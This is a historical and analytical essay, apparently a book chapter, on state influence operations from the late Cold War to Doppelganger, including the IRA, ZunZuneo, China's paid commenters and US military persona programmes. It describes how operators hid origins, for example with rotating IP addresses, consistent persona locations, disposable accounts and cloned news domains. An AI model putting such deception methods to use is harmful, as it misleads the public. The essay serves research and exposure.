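Defectors gave Western governments their clearest view of how Soviet-bloc departments worked. Szabo and Bittman had both testified to the Senate by 1971, but Washington did little with their testimony. During détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, officials did not want quarrels over forgeries to interfere with arms control, and scandals about domestic spying had made the CIA and the FBI cautious. Levchenko, who had defected from the KGB's Tokyo office, came forward at a better time, and his briefings in 1981 helped persuade sceptical diplomats that Soviet disinformation deserved a response.

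The Active Measures Working Group first met in 1981 under Dennis Kux, a career diplomat. It drew about 20 officials from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department, USIA and other agencies. The group met at most once a week and had no budget of its own. USIA posts and embassies sent in suspicious documents and articles, analysts at the State Department and the CIA examined them, and the group published what it could prove. The CIA also kept a computer database of forgeries. The group's first report, in October 1981, was four pages long and had a print run of 14,000 copies. Teams also travelled abroad, usually to two countries a week, to brief local intelligence services and journalists on how to recognise a fake.

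Kux wanted evidence strong enough to "get a grand jury indictment". He had become cautious after a well-informed Tass official picked the group's facts apart at an early press conference. In 1983 the group nearly blamed Moscow for a faked recording of a conversation between Reagan and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, but held back because the evidence was thin. Six months later the British punk band Crass admitted making it. The same standard slowed the group's work on the Ku Klux Klan letters of 1984. The clues in the letters fell short of proof, which came only from an FBI source inside the KGB who had helped to produce them, and the group had to find a way to publish its conclusion without getting him killed. No African country withdrew its athletes over the letters.

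Political considerations also decided what the group exposed. The Israelis once forged a transcript of talks between Weinberger and the Saudi government about tank sales and gave a copy to New York's mayor, Ed Koch. Kux recalled that when the group drafted a press statement, officials told its members to "go away and shut up". Other friendly governments reportedly forged documents too, and Washington did not challenge them. Published lists of the period's forgeries therefore overstate the Soviet share.

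The group was most productive in 1986 and 1987 under Kathleen Bailey, when it wrote two long reports for Congress. In 1988 USIA and Novosti agreed to meet regularly about disputed stories, and they later set up a fax line so that either side could complain quickly. The group then declined as its experts moved on and interest in Moscow's methods faded. The FBI sent Robert Hanssen, who was spying for the Soviet Union, to some of its later meetings.

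Schoen and Lamb make a strong case that the group was cheap and useful, but they go too far in suggesting that it raised the cost of disinformation enough to help bankrupt the Soviet Union. The CIA estimated Soviet spending at $3 billion, but most of that went to open propaganda and only a tiny part to forgery.

### Whether active measures achieved much

*What's Old Is New Again* concludes that Soviet disinformation in the West only magnified existing divisions. The largest campaigns offer some support for this conclusion. Moscow spent heavily on opposing new American missiles in Western Europe, but NATO began deploying them in 1983. When Reagan suggested that foreign agents were manipulating the American movement for a nuclear freeze, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee released the committee's findings and said that Soviet agents had not significantly influenced the movement.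 Harry Rositzke, who had watched the KGB for the CIA for 25 years, doubted that a journalist paid by the Soviets could get a slanted story past the editors of a big American newspaper.

Operations against individuals sometimes worked, and their effects were easier to measure because they could target a single decision. Since the 1960s, Soviet-bloc outlets had described George Griffin, an American diplomat, as a CIA agent. *Blitz* made the claim first, *Who's Who in the CIA* repeated it, and an Indian news service later accused him of trying to sabotage Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's aircraft. In 1981, despite American denials, Gandhi's government signaled that his posting to New Delhi would be too contentious, and Washington withdrew it.

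Larger effects are harder to attribute. In November 1979 armed militants seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, and Soviet diplomats spread the rumour that the United States and Israel were responsible. A Pakistani radio announcer mentioned the rumour during a cricket commentary. A crowd then attacked the American embassy in Islamabad, and several people died. Schoen and Lamb count this as a Soviet success, but the student group behind the attack had already been planning a protest there, modelled on those in Iran.

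Kux thought active measures worked gradually rather than through single decisive blows, like water dripping on a stone, which shows nothing after an hour and a hole after many years. The AIDS story is the best candidate for an effect of this kind. Research in the United States and South Africa, which Selvage and Nehring cite, links belief in AIDS conspiracies with riskier sex, less testing and poorer adherence to treatment. However, rumours that the American government had created the disease were already circulating in 1983 without the KGB's help. The KGB popularised the detail that the laboratory was Fort Detrick, so Selvage and Nehring treat any version that names it as probably descending, at least indirectly, from the Soviet campaign. This detail helps identify where a believer's story came from, but not whether that person would otherwise have believed a different one.

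## State operations on the early internet, 1990s–2013

In 1983 the KGB needed a newspaper, India's *Patriot*, to print its letter about AIDS. By the late 1990s anyone could publish such a letter worldwide for the modest yearly fee of a web address, without an editor's approval. An anonymous website could therefore replace a recruited journalist in getting a claim published, but a new site did not have readers who were used to believing it, as *Patriot* did.

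The web let intelligence officers publish material without meeting a journalist or paying a printer, either of whom might expose the operation. But a computer that hosts a website usually logs the numerical address of every machine that connects to it, and registering a web address creates another record. These records can last a long time. Rid, in *What Is Disinformation?*, describes tracking down a server that Russian spies had used in 1998 to break into hundreds of American military and government networks. A retired systems administrator had kept it under a desk at home near London for almost twenty years, and the log files and Russian hacking tools were still on it.

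### Theft first, publication later

That break-in was part of a campaign that began in the mid-1990s, the first known case of one state spying on another through computer networks. Intelligence services were stealing files online soon after the web appeared, but they were much slower to use the web for influence. Rid's fourth wave of disinformation built up gradually and peaked only in the mid-2010s.

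Part of the reason may be that a stolen document still needed a publisher whom people would believe. Bittman told Rid that leaking stolen papers had been standard practice for more than half a century, and in his day newspapers published them. Activists eventually filled that role online. A movement that favoured both radical transparency and anonymity grew up around hackers in the 1990s, and by about 2010 the people who leaked secrets to sites such as WikiLeaks were celebrities. An intelligence service could now hand over real files and let the public assume they came from a whistle-blower, as Russian military intelligence did with the Democratic Party's files in 2016.

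Rid argues that the internet made active measures cheaper, quicker and less risky, but also harder to steer and assess. Officers gained huge amounts of data on clicks and shares, but he thinks this data was itself largely disinformation. Publishing certainly became cheaper, but the now-public budgets and working papers of several operations from this period show that other costs hardly fell.

### The Pentagon's news websites

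The American military set up a news website for the Balkans during the Kosovo conflict of 1999. The Rendon Group, a contractor, started it as the Balkan Information Exchange, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Special Operations Command leads propaganda fight*. It later became the *Southeast European Times*, which employed local reporters and published in ten languages. A second site, *Magharebia*, covered North Africa. Both looked like ordinary news sites and covered sport and entertainment as well as politics. Stars and Stripes' *DOD taking to the Web to fight information war* (2007) put their combined cost at $4.7 million a year.

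Most of that money cannot have been spent on publishing. Farsetta reported for the website PR Watch that the Pentagon was paying about 50 journalists through a contractor to write for the Balkan site alone. A notice on the sites named the Defense Department as sponsor, though it was not immediately obvious. Because the sites disclosed their sponsor, they were white propaganda under the old American classification. A Senate committee later remarked on their "strong appearance of civilian journalism".

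In October 2008 the military's Special Operations Command invited bids for a larger programme, the Trans-Regional Web Initiative. The contractor had to keep studying each audience and its language, according to CESRAN's *Caspian Basin*, and the command would assess the results every quarter. General Dynamics won the contract, worth $10,116,177 in its first year, and The Register (2009) reported that the government expected between two and twelve sites. Even split across twelve sites, the first-year sum would be more than $840,000 per site.

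The programme grew to eight sites. *Setimes.com*, which covered the Balkans, did very well as public relations but poorly as news, according to the study *When Military Public Relations Professionals Enter the News Business*. The military closed two sites covering Africa in early 2015, and a statement in Nextgov's *DOD shutters two 'influence' websites covering Africa* (2015) described them as among "many websites out there". A much later network of Pentagon sites gets tens of millions of views, which Lawfare, an American website on law and security, attributes to paid advertising on the big platforms.

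When the U.S. military wanted to reach people quickly, it still used outlets that already had an audience. CIMA's *The Pentagon and Independent Media Update* (2015) reports that during the Iraq war the military wrote "good news" stories under invented bylines and placed them in Iraqi media, much as the KGB had done elsewhere. In Afghanistan, the military paid new radio stations well to run its messages.

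### Software for 500 invented people

Social media let operators reach people without first drawing them to a website, since a persona could join a conversation already under way. In June 2010 the US Air Force published a notice on the government's contracting website for an "Online Persona Management Service". The Air Force wanted licences for 50 users, each running up to ten personas, with the work to be done at an air base in Florida and in Kabul and Baghdad. According to The Drum's *US admits engaging in social media subversion* (2011), Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, later awarded a contract to a company called Ntrepid.

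Most of the items in the notice dealt with the traces that web users leave. Operators who were only reading a site would get a different, randomly chosen internet address every day, so that its owner would not notice the same visitor coming back. Each persona would have its own fixed address, because someone who posts from Amman on Monday and Lima on Tuesday looks false. The Air Force also wanted anonymously rented servers in eight places outside the United States, so that personas could seem to be posting from there. Each session would run on a simulated computer that the system deleted afterwards, along with any virus the operator had picked up.

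The personas had to be "technically, culturally" and geographically consistent. Software could handle the technical and geographical details and store each persona's biography, but it could not write convincing Pashto. The list did not include linguists, so the users needed the language skills themselves. An operator who divided an eight-hour day equally among ten personas would have 48 minutes for each, including time spent reading other people's posts.

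The news site Raw Story reported in February 2011 that the persona management software had cost millions of dollars. At $2 million, the lowest sum that fits that description, each of the 500 personas would have cost $4,000, excluding the cost of writing posts. The blog emptywheel quoted a Central Command spokesman who acknowledged the contract. In April, the activist Aaron Swartz asked the Air Force for the winning proposal and any documents on planned use, citing solicitation and contract numbers from public databases (*Persona Management Software*, 2011). The Air Force recorded his request as received in August. These records show what the military set out to buy, but not how many personas it ran or what they posted.

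### ZunZuneo

Cuba restricted internet access, but by 2008 it had begun letting ordinary citizens buy mobile phones. In June 2009, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) approved a project to send Cubans text messages. Its contractor, Creative Associates, had obtained 500,000 Cuban phone numbers for free. *US secretly created 'Cuban Twitter' to stir unrest* (Arce, 2014), an Associated Press investigation based on more than 1,000 pages of documents, traced the numbers to a contact inside Cubacel, the state mobile company. The source of the numbers told USAID's auditors that they were for sale on the street.

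The team tested the list in September 2009, around a concert in Havana by the Colombian singer Juanes. It sent half a million texts, including a poll on whether two local acts out of favour with the government should join Juanes on stage. Some 100,000 people answered, unaware that an American contractor was using the poll to gather information about them. A satirical artist, born in Havana and living in Chile, wrote the messages. He knew how Cubans joked, but nobody had told him who the client was.

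The public service, named ZunZuneo after Cuban slang for a hummingbird's call, opened in February 2010. Subscribers could receive news, and later write to followers and form groups, as on Twitter. The service had almost 25,000 subscribers within six months and about 40,000 by March 2011. USAID later put the peak at around 68,000. In *USAID ZunZuneo usership documents*, the journalist Musgrave requested the reports behind that number.

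The service's purpose is disputed. According to the AP's documents, the operators meant to attract a large audience with football, music and hurricane warnings, then introduce political content that might bring out "smart mobs", crowds that assemble at short notice. The USAID Office of Inspector General's *Review of USAID's Cuban Civil Society Support Program* (2015) lists the messages the project sent, mostly sports results and trivia, with a few political jokes in the early tests. The auditors found no sign that anyone had organised a smart mob. Both accounts can be true, because the project ended before it reached the size at which the operators planned to introduce political content.

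USAID called ZunZuneo discreet rather than covert, and State Department lawyers had argued in 2009 that Congress openly funded programmes for Cuba. But ZunZuneo was covert by the same test as the early Radio Free Europe, because its users did not know who ran it and the contractor intended that they never would. Mobile Accord, the Denver company that took over the service in July 2010, wrote, "There will be absolutely no mention of United States government involvement."

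Mobile Accord set up a Cayman Islands company with no employees, which paid a Spanish firm to send the texts. The servers were in Ireland, and some staff used aliases. Hiding the money from the Cuban government also made it harder for the U.S. government to track. The auditors found no evidence of fraud, but they noted that their own handbook lists hidden ownership, offshore accounts and false names as warning signs.

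### Why ZunZuneo closed

The project's twelve grants totaled $1,706,606, of which the grantees had spent $1,558,869, according to USAID's database. Spread over three years, that spending was between $7 and $13 a year for each user at the peak. Radio Free Europe cost about six dollars per listener in 2023 prices, based on the audience the State Department claimed.

A radio transmitter costs the same to run whether a thousand people tune in or a million, but ZunZuneo paid for every message to every subscriber, at a negotiated rate of four cents a text. At that rate, one message a day to 40,000 people comes to $584,000 a year, and the 200,000 subscribers the team had once hoped for would have cost $2.9 million a year. Much of what ZunZuneo paid went to the Cuban state, because Cubacel charged for delivery. Creative Associates could see that this would be embarrassing if it came out.

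The planners therefore wanted ZunZuneo to support itself. They discussed hiring a chief executive who would not know where the service came from and could negotiate with Cubacel in good faith. They also considered selling advertising and sought money from Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter. Few businesses wanted to advertise to Cubans, and no investor came forward. Meanwhile, the team kept ZunZuneo below one per cent of Cuba's text traffic so that the authorities would not notice it, and gave up the target of 200,000 users.

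In the spring of 2012 users had trouble reaching the website, and message credits ran out before new money arrived. The project ended that August. USAID says the funds had run out, while a Cuban blogger told the AP that intelligence officers had described the site as blacklisted. Blocking may well have hastened the end, but the auditors reported that the service had no income and no buyer, which is enough to explain it. One user, a student grateful for the free messages, had called it "the fairy godmother of cellphones". Users learned only in 2014 who had been behind it.

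### China's paid commenters

The Chinese government faced few of these difficulties when it used social media to influence its own citizens. Its commenters wrote in their own language for people like themselves, on platforms under the same government's authority. They are known as the "50-cent party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan, about eight American cents, for each post. Although this was not foreign influence work, it is the best-documented case before 2014 of a state producing disguised posts in bulk.

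In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in the southern province of Jiangxi. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. Most of the emails came from commenters sending in copies of their posts to claim credit, much as earlier officers sent press cuttings to headquarters. More than 200 government offices, from the tax bureau to village committees, had written 99.3 per cent of the posts. King and colleagues found no payment per post and no sign of automation. The commenters were officials who took on the posting as an extra task, probably as part of their jobs.

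When King and colleagues sorted 200 of the leaked posts by hand, they found no arguments and no taunts at foreign countries, although nearly everyone had assumed that the commenters argued with critics of the government. About 80 per cent of the whole set was what they call cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs or "I love China". To find out whether Zhanggong was typical, they identified commenters elsewhere without reading their posts, by looking for accounts that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, and that had ten followers or fewer. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64 per cent of the posts from such accounts were cheerleading and about 8 per cent were arguments or taunts.

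To check the method, the researchers wrote to these accounts, posing as ordinary users, and asked whether the owner had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for the work. Of those who replied, 59 per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent among commenters already known from the leak and 19 per cent among ordinary users. Only about one account in fifteen replied, but the close match between the first two figures is good evidence that the rule identified the right people.

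Their estimate of 448 million posts a year is less secure. They began with the 30,215 leaked posts from a single year. The leak contained 202 accounts that did almost nothing except post for the government, but their rule found 1,031 such accounts in the district, so they scaled up:

30,215 × 1,031 / 202 = 154,216 posts a year in Zhanggong

The district's rate was 0.531 posts per internet user. Applying that rate to the province gives 10.65 million posts, which implies about 20 million internet users there. The next step, however, divides the 10.65 million posts by 14.68 million users, which raises the rate to 0.7255, and multiplies that rate by China's 617.58 million users to reach 448 million. Using 20 million provincial users in both steps keeps the rate at 0.531 and gives a total of about 328 million. Both totals rest on the assumption that the whole country behaves like one district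 in an area with an unusually strong revolutionary history.

A little over half of the posts went to government websites. King and colleagues estimated that the other 212 million went to commercial platforms, where they made up about one in 380 of the roughly 80 billion posts a year. Their own figure of one in 178 also counts the posts on government sites. So few posts could hardly have drowned out other conversation year-round, but officials did not spread them evenly. On the evening of a deadly riot in the Xinjiang town of Shanshan in 2013, the Zhanggong office reported to its superiors that it had already produced hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

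King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to distract people from anything that might lead to protest. They have strong evidence that commenters avoided argument, but weaker evidence for this aim. Of the eight largest bursts of posting in the leak, two followed unexpected violence. The other six coincided with holidays, political meetings and official campaigns, including more than 18,000 posts around the spring festival for honouring the dead. King and colleagues note that officials fear protest at such times, but a propaganda office would also be busy then for ordinary reasons. They did not measure whether the posts distracted anybody.

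*Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, answered an early draft by King and colleagues with an editorial defending public opinion guidance as something Chinese society agreed was necessary. King and colleagues then analysed the reactions and found that, among comments that took a side, 82 per cent were supportive on the newspaper's own website, compared with 30 per cent on Weibo.

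### Exposure and delay

A public tender exposed the Air Force's persona software project, internal documents exposed ZunZuneo, and emails from its own mailbox exposed Zhanggong's operation. The Air Force had bought rotating IP addresses and ZunZuneo's managers had rented servers in a third country, and technical traces exposed neither project. All three operations were run by bureaucracies that produced the evidence while justifying their spending or reporting their work. Reporters noticed the persona software about eight months after the tender, but the AP did not describe ZunZuneo until twenty months after it had closed.

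States took up the web for influence operations about as quickly after its introduction as they had taken up radio. Regular radio broadcasting began around 1920. Goebbels ran a disguised station during the Spanish Civil War, and by 1941, some twenty years after broadcasting began, Germany and Britain both had permanent offices for such work. The web opened to the public in 1991. The Balkan site followed eight years later, but the peak Rid identifies in the mid-2010s, when Russia's Internet Research Agency was at work, came after more than twenty years.

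The delay in adopting a new medium looks much shorter when counted from the time the intended audience got access to it. USAID's contractors were texting Cubans about a year and a half after the Cuban government decided to let them buy phones. Weibo opened in 2009, and by early 2013 posting on it was routine office work in Zhanggong. Foreign researchers were already writing about paid commenters on older Chinese forums in 2008. These dates come from exposed operations, so states may have used each medium earlier.

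## Troll farms, leaks and cloned news sites, 2013–2023

The officials in Zhanggong posted in their own language for their fellow citizens, in between other duties. The Internet Research Agency, a company registered in Russia in July 2013, was soon paying people in St Petersburg to do similar work full time. By spring 2014, staff in one of its departments were writing in English and pretending to be Americans.

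Yevgeny Prigozhin, a caterer whose companies fed Russian schoolchildren and soldiers under state contracts, financed the agency. His role gave the Kremlin distance from its work, much as the exile committees had done for the CIA. He denied any connection for years, then said in February 2023 that he had founded the agency.

### Inside the Internet Research Agency

The U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, gives the fullest account of this troll farm, an office whose paid staff post under false identities. Prosecutors never had to prove the allegations in court, because the accused Russians stayed out of reach and the department dropped its case against Prigozhin's company Concord in 2020. Former employees have confirmed the main points.

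The agency had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, computing and finance. By July 2016, more than 80 people worked in the section aimed at Americans, which staff sometimes called the "translator project". Specialists, who ran the accounts, worked day and night shifts so that their posts would appear at plausible American hours, and managers gave them lists of American holidays. In June 2014, two employees spent three weeks touring nine states to gather material. Two years later, a Texas activist who thought he was writing to fellow Americans advised the agency to focus on "purple states", where either party could win.

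According to the U.S. Department of Justice, managers set the proportions of text, pictures and video, checked that posts sounded American, and decided which accounts would publish and which would only repost. In September 2016 a reviewer told the specialist behind "Secured Borders", a Facebook group about immigration, to attack Hillary Clinton more often. The computing department rented servers in the United States so that the accounts would seem to log in from there.

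Lyudmila Savchuk, who worked in a Russian-language section in early 2015, described the quotas to Adrian Chen for the *New York Times Magazine* article *The Agency* (2015). She worked two twelve-hour days, then had two days off. In each pair of shifts she had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts. Over 90 per cent of the items in her quota were comments to make the office's own blogs look busy. She was paid 41,000 roubles a month, then about $777.

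By 2016 several of the Internet Research Agency's fake American groups had hundreds of thousands of followers, and a Twitter account that posed as the Tennessee Republican Party had more than 100,000. The agency's staff also used their false identities to organise rallies. They paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to stand in it dressed as Hillary Clinton in prison uniform. In May 2016, three days before Yevgeny Prigozhin's birthday, they persuaded someone to stand outside the White House with a sign wishing their "boss" a happy 55th birthday. On 12 November, four days after the election, one of their groups held a rally in New York for Donald Trump and another held one against him.

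### What a post cost

According to the indictment, Prigozhin's programme, Project Lakhta, had a monthly budget of over 73 million roubles, or about $1.25 million, in September 2016. The money paid for operations aimed at audiences in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union as well as interference in the American election.

The chief accountant's records give a better figure for the project's spending. Holt (2018), in the FBI affidavit *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova*, reported that the project spent about 720 million roubles, or $12 million, in all of 2016, 18 per cent less than twelve months at the September rate. The budget covered everything from office rent and rubbish collection to domain names, proxy servers and payments to "activists". Several of the companies on the books were Russian news outlets. In the first half of 2018 the project budgeted about $84,000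 for advertising on Facebook and Instagram and for bloggers and accounts on Twitter, less than one per cent of a proposed total of over $10 million. The agency reached its audience mostly through accounts that people chose to follow.

The accounts do not show what the American work cost, so any price per post rests on assumptions. Meduza's *Translators, psychologists and inventors* (2018) cites records showing about 500 employees. If the 80 people on the translator project took a proportional share of the money, it cost about $1.9 million a year. New Knowledge, a company that analysed the agency's data for the US Senate, counted about 61,500 Facebook posts and 116,000 Instagram posts, mostly from 2015 to 2017. Three years at the 2016 rate gives:

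$12 million × 80/500 × 3 / 178,000 = about $32 a post

But the same people also tweeted. New Knowledge counted 10.4 million tweets, many of them in Russian. If the translator project produced three million, the average cost falls to about $1.80. Savchuk's wage alone comes to 50 to 60 cents per item in her quota. The estimates vary so widely because a retweet can take one click while a good picture with a caption may take an hour, and because nobody outside the agency knows how it divided its money between countries.

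If all 500 employees had earned what Savchuk did, their pay for the year would have totalled 246 million roubles, about a third of the spending in 2016. Managers and good writers of English presumably earned more, but some of the 500 were technicians and accountants, so writers' pay may have been well under half of the total.

### Whether the tweets changed votes

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is the best study of the agency's effect on voters. The polling company YouGov surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans several times during the 2016 campaign, and the respondents agreed to share their Twitter accounts. The researchers used Twitter's published list of the agency's accounts to count how many of its posts might have appeared in each person's feed. They then checked whether people with more exposure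 had changed their opinions or choice of candidate more than people with less.

*Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (*Phys.org*, 2023) reported that one per cent of the respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian material, and that most of those who saw a lot of it were already strong Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

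The finding has limits. Most of the exposure was concentrated in one per cent of the 1,500 respondents, or 15 people, too few to study separately. Trump won the presidency by carrying Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each, and a survey of this size cannot rule out an effect that small. The study also covered only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that the agency's posts may have reached 126 million people on its platform. But the exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, most of whom were going to vote for Trump anyway, which is a reason to expect little effect on votes.

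In a statement from the University of Copenhagen (2023), Eady suggested that even if the tweets changed no votes, Americans who believed that Russian meddling had worked may have lost confidence in the election. That loss would be due as much to the campaign's exposure as to the campaign itself, and the study did not measure it.

### The stolen emails of 2016

The survey also did not examine the other Russian operation that year. Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, broke into the computers of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party, and the email account of John Podesta, chairman of Clinton's campaign. They first tried to publish the files themselves, opening a website called DCLeaks on 8 June 2016. They presented it as the work of American activists and promoted it through a Facebook page and fake American personas.

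A week later, when the DNC announced that Russians had hacked it, the officers invented Guccifer 2.0, a Romanian hacker who claimed sole credit. American prosecutors found that users of a GRU server in Moscow had spent 37 minutes that afternoon searching for English phrases such as "worldwide known" and "think twice about". The phrases appeared in Guccifer's first blog post that evening.

The DCLeaks website eventually drew over a million page views, but the officers' social media posts did poorly. CyberScoop reported that 22 posts on the DCLeaks Facebook page received 834 reactions, comments and shares in four months, or about 38 each. On 22 June WikiLeaks wrote to Guccifer asking for new material and promising "a much higher impact than what you are doing". The prosecutors' account refers to "Organization 1", which the Press Herald identified as WikiLeaks. After some failed attempts, the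 officers sent WikiLeaks an encrypted file on 14 July with instructions for opening an archive of the stolen documents.

WikiLeaks published more than 20,000 DNC emails and other documents on 22 July, three days before the party's convention. According to Illinois Public Media, the release embarrassed the party's leaders, and its chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, resigned. From 7 October until the day before the election, WikiLeaks released over 50,000 of Podesta's documents in about 33 batches, giving reporters new material almost every day. The WikiLeaks releases reached Category Six of the Breakout Scale because a party leader lost her post, while the DCLeaks page had barely left Category One.

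WikiLeaks had an audience and a reputation for publishing genuine documents, and the emails were genuine. Reporters could check them with the people who had written them, and had reason to print them whatever the source. Bangor Daily News' *Russians struggled to spread DNC files until WikiLeaks helped, report says* (2019) notes that American journalists played an unwitting part in a Russian operation. Their position resembled that of the officials who vouched for the Sisson documents, except that the 2016 documents were real. The GRU could choose when to hand over the files but could not control which emails newspapers quoted.

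The Stanford Internet Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* found the same pattern in other GRU work. When the hackers stole athletes' medical records from the World Anti-Doping Agency, their Facebook posts drew little interest, but *Wired* and the *Guardian* wrote about the theft. The GRU also ran the Inside Syria Media Center, which claimed to report from Syria and supported its president, Bashar al-Assad. The center's 5,367 Facebook posts averaged 0.1 likes each, but the GRU used six invented authors to offer its articles to sympathetic websites, and 142 sites reposted the material. The KGB had laundered stories in a similar way through *Patriot*, but much more slowly.

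The leaks were also cheap to publish. Prosecutors traced a little over $95,000 that the officers had moved through cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin to pay for servers, domain names and other equipment. This sum excludes the officers' salaries, but it is less than one per cent of what Project Lakhta spent in the same year.

It is uncertain whether the leaks decided the election. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communications scholar, argued in a 2018 book that they probably had more effect than the trolls, because they changed what the news media covered in the final weeks. This is plausible, but hard to test. Radio researchers could compare villages that received a broadcast with villages where a hill blocked it, but national coverage of the emails reached the whole electorate at once, so there was no similar group of voters who had missed it.

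### Six years of unread forgeries

Secondary Infektion, the Russian operation whose one major success was the leak of British trade papers, used almost the opposite methods to the Internet Research Agency. In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo, Francois and colleagues (2020) traced more than 2,500 items that the operation posted in seven languages between January 2014 and early 2020. They found about 250 suspected forgeries, roughly 40 a year. The CIA had attributed four or five major forgeries of American documents a year to the KGB. The two counts are not directly comparable, because many of the newer forgeries were crude images, but the operators no longer needed an editor to accept each one.

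The operators also had no editor to bring them readers. At first they ran a few long-lived personas, such as a Russian blogger called the Blue Man, who won a modest following. From mid-2016 they relied on new accounts that they used for one post and abandoned, usually within an hour. This prevented investigators from tracing one account to the next, but it also meant that readers could not follow them, so each post started with no audience.

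Some forums rejected the posts automatically because the accounts were only hours old, but the operators kept using the same method. A petition to move or cancel the 2018 Winter Olympics, from which Russia's team was barred, gained four supporters. A video about American police violence had fewer than 50 views five years after its release. When people did respond, they often mocked the posts or called the author a Russian troll.

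Many forgeries had mistakes that the KGB's forgers would have recognised. One letter misspelled the surname of its supposed signatory, the head of Sweden's defence research agency, and another got the Spanish foreign minister's name wrong. The English was often stilted. A supposed letter from a US congressman began "US Congress highly appreciates Missouri House of Representatives achievements". Better English might have drawn less mockery, but the new accounts would still have had no followers.

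The trade papers of 2019 succeeded because they were apparently genuine and because someone emailed them to British activists and the Labour Party. The operators had already posted them on Reddit, with little result. Nimmo and colleagues could not establish who ran Secondary Infektion or why it continued for so long. They suggest that the staff may have worked to production quotas, which would explain why they kept going despite failure. The operators may instead have had a measure of success that outsiders cannot see.

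### The American accounts

American operations in the same period had similar trouble finding readers. In July and August 2022 Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook, removed two overlapping groups of accounts that had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Some posed as independent news outlets and others as local people. The companies gave data to the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published a joint analysis, *Unheard Voice* (2022).

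The Twitter data covered ten years and included 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two accounts with the most followers declared a link to the American military. In November 2022 Meta said people associated with the military were behind the network it had removed.

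Reuters revealed a more serious case two years later. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) reported that the US military had tried to turn Filipinos against Chinese medical supplies, including the Sinovac vaccine, the first available to most of them. Reuters identified at least 300 Twitter accounts that matched descriptions by former officials. Most were created in the summer of 2020 and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". In Central Asia and the Middle East, the campaign told Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatine and were therefore forbidden by Islam. It ran until mid-2021.

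The Pentagon did not deny the campaign. It told Reuters that it used social media to counter hostile influence, and pointed out that China had falsely blamed the United States for the pandemic. A military audit criticised the contractor, General Dynamics, for not properly hiding the accounts' origin. The same company had built the Pentagon's network of news websites a decade earlier.

Few Filipinos were vaccinated by mid-2021, but vaccines were in short supply and a 2017 scare over a dengue vaccine had already damaged public trust. Nobody has measured how many people the accounts reached or deterred from vaccination. Judged by the same standard as the KGB's AIDS story, the Philippine campaign was black propaganda that could have led to deaths, however many people it reached. The AIDS story spread much further, through newspapers in dozens of countries, while the surviving evidence of the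 Philippine campaign comes mostly from social media.

### Doppelganger and its paymasters

The operators of Doppelganger published false articles on copies of newspaper websites to exploit the newspapers' reputations. They registered web addresses that differed from the real ones only in the ending, such as .ltd in place of .de, and copied the newspapers' designs. The menus often led to the genuine site, so only the article was false. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, named at least 17 cloned outlets in its *Doppelganger* report (2022), including *Der Spiegel*, *Bild* and the *Guardian*. Most of the articles attacked Ukraine or the sanctions on Russia.

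A newspaper's readers type its real address or open its app, so the operators of the cloned sites had to bring people to each article through advertisements and fake accounts that posted links under other people's comments. When Meta removed the network's accounts in September 2022, it counted 703 Facebook pages with about 4,000 followers in total. The network had spent about $105,000 on advertising.

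The investigative site VSquare found in leaked files that the Social Design Agency, a contractor, credited its bots with 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. The total does not show whether anyone read the comments.

Rid argued in a 2024 essay for *Foreign Affairs* that the contractor had misled its sponsors in the Kremlin at least as much as its targets, and that alarmed Western coverage had helped the campaign most. The sponsors could not easily see how French or German readers reacted, so they depended on figures the contractor chose. The contractor wanted the next payment, and comments and press cuttings are much easier to count than changed opinions. Cold War officers overstated their results for similar reasons, but they worked for the service that read their reports, and a company competing for contracts has more to gain by exaggerating.

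The leaked files contain no good independent evidence that Doppelganger changed what Europeans thought, though the agency had every reason to include some. Its overselling does not prove that the campaign failed, since a contractor may exaggerate a real effect. Some sponsors may also have known that the figures were inflated and passed them upwards anyway.

### How platforms find a network

Journalists exposed the Internet Research Agency long before the platforms acted. According to DFRLab's *Matching Mueller's Explosive Indictment* (2018), much of what the prosecutors described had been public since 2014. The agency deleted email accounts in response to those early reports but kept operating. Facebook did not announce until 6 September 2017 that it had removed 470 accounts and pages, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Fake Americans online were Russian operators, investigation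 finds* (2017). A week later, an agency employee wrote to a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that she was busy covering tracks.

Since then, the platforms have built teams to look for such networks. They usually begin with a lead, such as one suspicious account or a tip from the police, and search for connected accounts. They can see the internet address, device, telephone number and payment card behind an account, which readers cannot. Shared infrastructure is often the strongest link. In the GRU case, the same pool of bitcoin paid for the server that hosted DCLeaks and for the connection officers used to log in to Guccifer's Twitter account.

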